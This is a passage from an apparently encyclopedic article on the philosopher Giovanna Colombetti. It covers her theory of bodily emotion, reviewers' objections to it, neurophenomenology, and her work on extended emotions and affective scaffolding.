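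Suppose a woman at a job interview notices that her mouth is dry and starts to worry about it. Her body is then the object of her attention. If she is thinking about the questions instead, she may still feel her tension strongly, and Colombetti calls this a foreground bodily feeling. In a background feeling, the body is much less noticeable, and she feels it mainly in the way things appear to her, as when the panel seems hostile and the room seems small.

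Colombetti can therefore reply to Goldie that an emotion may seem not to be bodily because the bodily feeling is in the background. The distinction also suggests how appraisal through the body might feel, since the hostile look of the panel would partly consist in the woman's tension. The danger is that one can postulate a background feeling whenever somebody reports no bodily feeling. Colombetti (2013) is more careful in *Some ideas for the integration of neurophenomenology and affective neuroscience*. She expects skilled interviewing to reveal subtle feelings people had overlooked, but allows that it may also reveal emotions that people do not experience as bodily. This makes the claim that all emotion experience is bodily a hypothesis, which seems the right way to treat it.

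Seniuk thought the chapter on these feelings was the book's weak point. He objected that Colombetti does not say how a feeling differs from an emotion, or at what level of consciousness an emotion appears. Her other writings suggest an answer to the first objection, that an emotion is a pattern of the whole organism, including changes in hormones and nerves that nobody feels, while bodily feelings are part of the experience of it. But she does not explain which parts of the pattern a person becomes aware of, or why, so the second objection remains unanswered.

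Seniuk also regretted that the chapter leaves out Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist who described how a body grasps a situation and responds to it without first thinking about it. Colombetti draws on his idea of the lived body elsewhere.

### Perceiving other people's emotions

In the last chapter of *The Feeling Body*, Colombetti considers how people recognise what others feel. Simulation theorists hold that people do this by reproducing the other person's state in themselves. Colombetti argues instead that people perceive emotions directly in one another's bodies. She calls this "basic empathy", and thinks that sympathy, or feeling *for* someone, presupposes it.

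DeLancey replied that people misread emotions and sometimes fake them, so strictly speaking we cannot perceive emotions directly. But people also misjudge the size of things they see, and that alone does not show that they infer size. His stronger objection is that Colombetti's account relies on automatic abilities to mirror and mimic other people, and a simulation theorist may call the use of those abilities simulation.

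### Does the theory predict anything?

DeLancey had a similar worry about the book's treatment of basic emotions. Colombetti argues that the researchers who first listed these emotions chose them arbitrarily, and that others may be just as common across cultures. DeLancey thought that most defenders of basic emotions would be delighted to learn of more. Seniuk drew the stronger conclusion that there is no evidence for the basic emotions on the list, but that does not follow, because a badly chosen list may still include an emotion, such as fear, that has an inherited mechanism.

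DeLancey could not think of any test that would distinguish Colombetti's theory from Ekman's, and he suspected that every defender of basic emotions would gladly accept her description of emotional episodes. He contrasted her theory with enactive theories of perception, which can be tested. If seeing is a way of interacting with the environment, another sense should become somewhat like vision when it interacts with the environment in similar ways, and researchers have been testing this.

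Her 2013 article gives a partial answer. Researchers disagree about whether each emotion has its own pattern of activity in the brain and body. Reviews that pooled many brain-imaging studies found that the active areas varied between studies, although the amygdala was active in a large proportion of those on fear. Barrett concluded that emotions do not have distinctive patterns. Colombetti suspects instead that the studies mixed different kinds of fear. She writes that her fear of a viper on a hiking trail feels different from her fear before a talk to a critical audience, and different again from her fear for the television detective Sarah Lund in a dark corridor. If each kind has its own pattern, a study that treats them all as "fear" may find no stable pattern.

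### Studying experience, brain and body together

Finding such varieties requires better descriptions than the usual questionnaires provide. On the Differential Emotions Scale, for instance, people rate from 1 to 5 how scared or angry they feel, but they don't describe what being scared is like. Colombetti turned to neurophenomenology, a method Varela proposed in 1996. Participants learn to turn their attention from the object of an experience to the experience itself, and to let it unfold without judging it or looking for its cause. An interviewer asks open questions and helps them relive the moment slowly. Researchers use the descriptions to interpret their measurements, which in turn help them prompt more precise descriptions.

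Neurophenomenologists had so far concentrated on the brain. Colombetti wanted to add measurements of the rest of the body, such as heartbeat and breathing, and called this approach "neuro-physio-phenomenology".

She found an experiment that came quite close to it. In 2010 Neil Harrison and colleagues showed participants two kinds of film, one of people vomiting as they smelled and ate repulsive food, the other of surgical operations. After each film the participants rated how disgusted, faint and nauseated they felt. The researchers also recorded activity in the heart, the stomach and the insula, a brain region that registers the state of the body.

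The two kinds of film produced similar ratings for disgust and faintness, but the vomiting films made people more nauseated. They also produced more of the fast, irregular stomach activity known as tachygastria, and a different pattern in the insula. A questionnaire with only the question "How disgusted are you?" would not have revealed the difference. Colombetti suspects that research on fear has missed differences in the same way.

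Harrison and colleagues still chose the two categories of disgust, and the words for the ratings, in advance. Under Colombetti's method, an interviewer would first ask participants to describe the experience in their own words. The researchers would then group the descriptions and check whether responses in the heart, stomach and brain differed between the groups. Comparing people who describe the *same* film differently would help, because the sight of vomiting might upset the stomach whatever kind of disgust a person feels. It would count against a single program for an emotion if its varieties had no bodily pattern in common, though Ekman could treat them as variants if they shared a core. This is at least the sort of test DeLancey wanted, though only of a strict version of Ekman's theory.

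The method also depends on people being able to report accurately what happens in their bodies. A 2002 study by Pierre Philippot and colleagues gives some evidence that they can. The researchers asked participants to bring on sadness, anger, fear or happiness by changing their breathing, and the breathing patterns the participants reported matched those measured for these emotions in earlier research. Other participants, told only to breathe in these ways, came to feel the corresponding emotions.

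In 2010, Jocelyn Sze and colleagues compared meditators, dancers and people without training. The meditators reported the most awareness of their inner organs, but their reports did not correlate with their cardiac activity. The researchers blamed their questionnaire, which had not asked about actual bodily feelings. Colombetti thinks better interviews might help. But training may also teach people to report more without making them more accurate, and only comparison with bodily measurements can show which explanation is right.

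DeLancey's last objection was about the interviewer. Colombetti recommends a list of questions that the interviewer need not follow strictly or put to everyone. DeLancey pointed out that an interviewer can encourage the desired answer without either person noticing, and may gradually drop questions that produce unwelcome results. Colombetti would reply that interviewers should train themselves to set their assumptions aside, and that standard questionnaires contain assumptions too. Both points are fair, but trying to set assumptions aside does not control for bias. DeLancey suggested using interviewers who do not know the hypothesis, which is compatible with Colombetti's proposal. In the disgust experiment, for example, the interviewer would not need to know what anyone expected to find in the stomach recordings.

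## Objects, places and feeling: work and posts since 2015

*The Feeling Body* is mostly about what happens inside an organism. In the book, other people and physical surroundings influence emotions but are not part of them. During the same years, Colombetti and Tom Roberts were asking whether an emotion could include things outside the organism. Since then she has written mainly about the objects and places people use to change how they feel.

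Three claims about such objects are easy to confuse. A musician and her saxophone show what each one adds:

- Objects influence feelings. The musician hears a slow ballad and becomes sad.
- Objects support feelings in lasting ways. After years of practice, she relies on her saxophone to express and explore her sadness, and without it her emotional life would be poorer.
- Objects form part of the physical basis of feelings. While she plays, her brain, the rest of her body and the saxophone together produce her sadness.

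Nobody disputes that objects influence feelings. In two papers that appeared in print in 2015, Colombetti defended further claims. She argued with Joel Krueger, a colleague at Exeter, that objects can support feelings, and with Roberts that objects can be part of the physical basis of feelings. The claim about the physical basis is much stronger, because a thing can depend on something that is not part of it, as a plant depends on sunlight.

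### A diary and a saxophone

In *Extending the extended mind*, Colombetti and Roberts (2014) argue that anyone who counts Otto's notebook as part of his memory should also accept that objects can be part of emotions, moods and even character traits. They do not defend the extended mind thesis itself.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had doubted that the idea could apply to emotions, since Otto can keep addresses in a notebook but hardly his longings, which he has to feel in his body. Colombetti and Roberts reply that the notebook doesn't have to function as a memory by itself, only together with Otto. In the same way, an object can be part of an emotional system without having feelings itself.

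Colombetti and Roberts's main example of a long-standing emotion is Eve's resentment of her parents. Eve keeps a diary of the things they do that anger her, and rereading it renews her anger even when the rest of her life is going well. Without the diary, she might forget much of what they did. If she went over the same complaints in her head, people would readily call her resentful, so Colombetti and Roberts conclude that the diary is part of the physical basis of her resentment.

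A referee suggested that the diary might extend only Eve's beliefs about her parents, which then make her angry in the ordinary way. Colombetti and Roberts answer that the diary could contain pictures instead of sentences. They also imagine an anxious man who becomes a calmer person by regularly squeezing a stress ball, which gives him nothing to believe. This deals with the referee's worry, but Eve's case has another weakness, because she rereads her diary only sometimes, while Otto uses his notebook all the time. The diary could simply be a recurring cause of her anger, like a brother who phones now and then to complain about their parents.

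Colombetti and Roberts apply Clark's comparison with a turbocharged engine to emotions that are happening now. The engine uses its own exhaust to force more air into itself, so the turbocharger counts as part of what generates the power. They describe a jazz saxophonist grieving for her best friend. Her sadness affects the rhythm, tone and volume of her playing, and the music changes her sadness, which affects what she plays next. The loop is clearest when she improvises, because she has not decided in advance what to play.

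Colombetti and Roberts are more cautious about how the sadness feels. Clark thinks consciousness stays in the head, because only the brain seems able to combine information fast enough. Colombetti and Roberts allow that what the saxophonist feels at any one moment may depend on her brain alone, but insist that a full explanation of how the feeling develops must mention the saxophone. That is plausible, but someone who thinks the saxophone only supports her grief could agree.

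### Affective niches

In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger apply Sterelny's notion of scaffolding to feelings. Scaffolding is the support that people build into their surroundings to help them think. Sterelny had drawn on the biology of niche construction. A beaver's dam, for example, changes the place where the beaver lives, which then changes how the beaver behaves. Colombetti and Krueger say that people construct "affective niches" in the same way. They leave aside whether objects are ever part of an emotion, because they think that dispute comes down to different intuitions about the mind and cannot progress much further.

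These supports vary in how much people trust them. People trust a map when they believe it is accurate, and a playlist when they are confident it will cheer them up. The supports also vary in how closely a person and a thing have adapted to each other, which Colombetti and Krueger call entrenchment. The sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann found that women fill their handbags with lucky charms, old theatre tickets, letters and small weapons, which give them peace of mind, fond memories or confidence. One woman said that being without her bag felt like an amputation.

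Musical instruments are Colombetti and Krueger's best example of entrenchment. The pianist Cristina Ortiz said in 2012 that if somebody took her piano away "it would be my death, because I live through the piano". They add that a musician's knowledge that she can turn to her instrument may affect which difficulties she is willing to face. This claim concerns her life over many years, whereas the loop between the saxophonist and her music lasts only while she plays.

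People support one another's feelings too. When a mother suddenly stops responding and keeps her face still, her baby turns away, becomes distressed and tries to soothe itself. Babies of clinically depressed mothers react less to the still face and are worse at telling a neutral expression from a smile. Colombetti and Krueger infer that babies actively choose whom to rely on, and look elsewhere when they lose trust. The experiments show that babies expect a response, but a baby could turn away from an unresponsive face without choosing another source of comfort.

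Not every niche is good for the person in it. One example is the gambling machine, which a company designs to keep people playing. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll studied machines that adjust their payouts to each customer's style of play, and gamblers told her that they lost all sense of the machine as a separate thing.

In *Affective affordances and psychopathology* (2018), Krueger and Colombetti apply these ideas to severe depression and schizophrenia. A familiar café or a favourite record can normally help someone feel better. They argue that people with these conditions can lose access to such help, which makes their emotional life less stable. This could be a reason to consider a patient's surroundings in treatment. Their argument does not show that the loss comes first, since depression may itself make the record seem pointless.

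### Can a living system include something lifeless?

The argument about Eve and the saxophonist relies on Clark's view that a thing's function is what matters. Enactivists think that a mind also requires a living system, and a saxophone is not alive. In *Enactive affectivity, extended* (2015), Colombetti tried to show that enactivists can still accept extended emotions.

She built on a 2009 article in which Di Paolo discussed insects that breathe underwater from a bubble of air trapped in tiny hairs on their bodies. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more passes into the bubble from the surrounding water. The bubble is not alive, but it helps keep the insect alive, and the insect's activity keeps the exchange going. Di Paolo concluded that the living system can include the bubble. Colombetti added that if living systems make sense of their surroundings, and sense-making is always affective,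 then the physical basis of the insect's affectivity can also include the bubble. She suggested more tentatively that human moods might extend too, and returned to the improvising saxophonist.

One referee asked why she did not accept the more intuitive view that the bubble only supports the insect's life. Colombetti replied that she was working out what enactivism implies, so her conclusion holds only if the enactivist account of life is correct. This is a fair reply, but enactivists could still disagree with her conclusion. They could accept that organisms maintain themselves and still say that a living system ends at the boundary it produces, which would place the bubble outside it.

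The step from insects to musicians is harder. The insect needs its bubble to stay alive underwater, but a saxophone at most helps to maintain the player's mood. For the comparison to work, the mood must itself be a self-sustaining pattern, and an enactivist has to explain why helping to sustain a mood is enough when the original argument was about sustaining life.

### Incorporation

*Affective incorporation* (Colombetti, 2016) distinguishes two ways a body can take something into itself. In "habit-incorporation" it acquires a skill or a manner, such as a culture's way of expressing emotion. In "object-incorporation" it takes in a thing. Merleau-Ponty's examples of this include a blind person using a cane, a woman who ducks through a doorway to protect the feather in her hat, and a driver who can tell without checking that his car will fit through a gap.

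Colombetti gave *niin & näin* three examples of incorporation that involve feelings. A drug becomes part of the chemistry of a new mood. A smart suit becomes part of how someone thinks she looks to others, and makes her more confident. A musical instrument becomes part of the body with which a musician expresses herself. The drug differs from the other two examples because people do not normally experience an antidepressant as part of their own bodies.

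Colombetti and Krueger also explain how an instrument differs from a cane. A blind person feels the pavement *through* the cane and hardly notices the cane itself. A saxophonist does not use her instrument to perceive something else. She has to stay aware of the saxophone and how she is playing it, though she does not experience it as a separate object.

None of this shows whether the saxophone is part of the physical basis of her sadness. She might feel that it is part of her even if the sadness depends only on her brain and body. Eve's diary could be part of her resentment even if she always experiences it as a book she is holding.

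### Emotions and the brain

Colombetti has also continued to argue that emotions involve the rest of the organism as well as the brain. In 2019 she and Eder Zavala published "Are emotional states based in the brain?", a physiological critique of what they call "affective brainocentrism". She told *niin & näin* that the brain and the rest of the organism continuously influence each other through the nerves, the bloodstream and the immune system. If so, the brain's part in an emotion is difficult to separate from the body's.

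A neuroscientist could accept these connections and still say that hormones *cause* emotions that take place in the brain. Similarly, a saxophone could support an emotion without being part of it. But the case for counting hormones as part of an emotion is stronger, because the brain and body interact continuously while a person is alive.

### Five kinds of affective scaffold

In *Emoting the Situated Mind* (2020), Colombetti classifies the objects that people use to influence their feelings. She adapted the philosopher Richard Heersmink's classification of cognitive tools, such as maps and thermometers. Heersmink had drawn on Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs.

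| Type | How it affects someone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Iconic | It resembles something else | A picture of a loved one |
| Indexical | It has a causal connection with something else | A sweater knitted by one's grandmother |
| Symbolic | It stands for something else by convention | A candle that represents the light of Christ at Easter |
| Psychoactive | It changes mood or alertness once inside the body | Coffee drunk to stay awake |
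| Sensory | It looks, sounds, smells, tastes or feels a certain way | The smell of freshly baked bread |

Iconic, indexical and symbolic scaffolds work because a person takes them to refer to something, while psychoactive and sensory ones do not need interpreting. Colombetti shows how interpretation can change a response by describing her own experience of a still life by the Flemish painter Osias Beert. At first she liked the vivid red of the cherries and strawberries and barely noticed a dragonfly on the table. Then she read that the fruit represents human souls and the dragonfly the devil waiting to corrupt them. The dragonfly now seemed ominous, and the red made her think of the flames in Dante's *Inferno*.

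For this reason she classifies objects by how people use them. A wedding ring is symbolic for someone who sees it as a promise, indexical for someone who remembers the ceremony, and sensory for someone who likes its weight on her finger. A scarf is an indexical scaffold for a woman who believes her grandmother knitted it, even if she is wrong. The grieving musician's saxophone might be sensory because of its sound and also indexical, if it was a present from her friend. The taxonomy can therefore explain why an object moves a particular person, but knowing only the object is not enough to predict what she will feel.

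### What would not count as scaffolding?

Saarinen (2020), in *What can the concept of affective scaffolding do for us?*, objected that Colombetti and Krueger had never clearly defined the limits of scaffolding. He found two conditions in their article: people actively change their surroundings in order to change how they feel, and people and surroundings influence each other. A musician with her instrument meets both. But Colombetti and Krueger also include taking Prozac and putting on a soft sweater, where a person chooses something that then simply acts on her. They also include an occasional holiday, and Saarinen asks what the holidaymaker is supposed to interact with.

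Krueger later doubted that lighting candles to relax would count as scaffolding, because the candles do not respond to the person's mood. Saarinen points out that Prozac does not respond either. Krueger had also described music used for torture as scaffolding, although the victim has no control over it. If all these cases count, most feelings are scaffolded.

Saarinen considers stricter criteria but prefers to accept the broad concept. On his minimal definition, scaffolding occurs whenever people manipulate the environment to support their own or another person's feelings. In his view, researchers should then ask in each case whether the concept reveals anything new. A hot shower would count as scaffolding, but calling it that would reveal little.

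This solution is practical, but if a single hot shower is scaffolding, the claim that objects support feelings is hardly stronger than the claim that they influence them. The detailed study of trust, entrenchment and control remains distinctive. The philosopher Jan Slaby had already criticised this research for concentrating on individuals who pick tools for their own purposes. He wanted more attention to how institutions shape people's feelings, for example when employees have to be reachable by phone at all hours. The gambling machines Schüll describes also fit his criticism well.

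Other philosophers have applied the idea of scaffolding to robots and artificial agents.

Colombetti's taxonomy, published later in 2020, distinguishes kinds of scaffold but does not settle whether an object is one. She gave a more direct answer in the announcement for an April 2026 talk, Mind & Life Europe's *MLE Friends Talk with Prof Giovanna Colombetti* (2026), which defines "material affective scaffolding" as the activity of making or using objects and spaces to influence affective states. This definition requires someone to act, but the object need not respond, so Prozac and candles both count. In practice, that puts her close to Saarinen's broad concept.

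### *Feeling with Things*

The talk was about her recently completed second book, *Feeling with Things: Toward a Theory of Material Affective Scaffolding*. She planned to discuss what counts as a scaffold, who scaffolds whom, and whether people know that they are doing it. She also planned to ask whether scaffolds are permanent, whether some feelings require them, and whether they can be extensions of the mind. Several of these questions are close to Saarinen's, and the last was also a topic of Colombetti's work with Roberts.

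In April 2026 Colombetti expected MIT Press to publish *Feeling with Things* later that year, but a bookseller lists it for 18 May 2027. According to the bookseller's description, the book examines how objects and buildings shape feelings, a subject largely neglected until recently in research on how the mind depends on its surroundings. The description lists warm baths, favourite songs, dimmed lights and well-chosen outfits as everyday ways of changing how one feels.

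### Posts

As of late 2026, Colombetti is Professor of Philosophy at Exeter, in what is now the Department of Social and Political Sciences, Philosophy, and Anthropology. With Rebecca Lynch she leads a research group at Egenis, the university's centre for the study of the life sciences. The university's *Mind, Body and Culture* page describes the group as bringing together philosophers, anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists. In 2022 she wrote with Ulrike Steinert about objects and emotions in ancient Mesopotamia. She has also worked recently with Susanne Ravn on how dancers engage emotionally with the places where they perform.

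She is also an honorary adjunct professor in the Faculty of Health Sciences at the University of Southern Denmark, and in 2020 she was affiliated with the University of Wollongong in Australia. Her term as a chief editor of *Emotion Review*, the journal of the International Society for Research on Emotion, was due to end in December 2025. Her biography on Mind & Life Europe's website still listed that role in April 2026, so either the journal extended her term or the biography was out of date.
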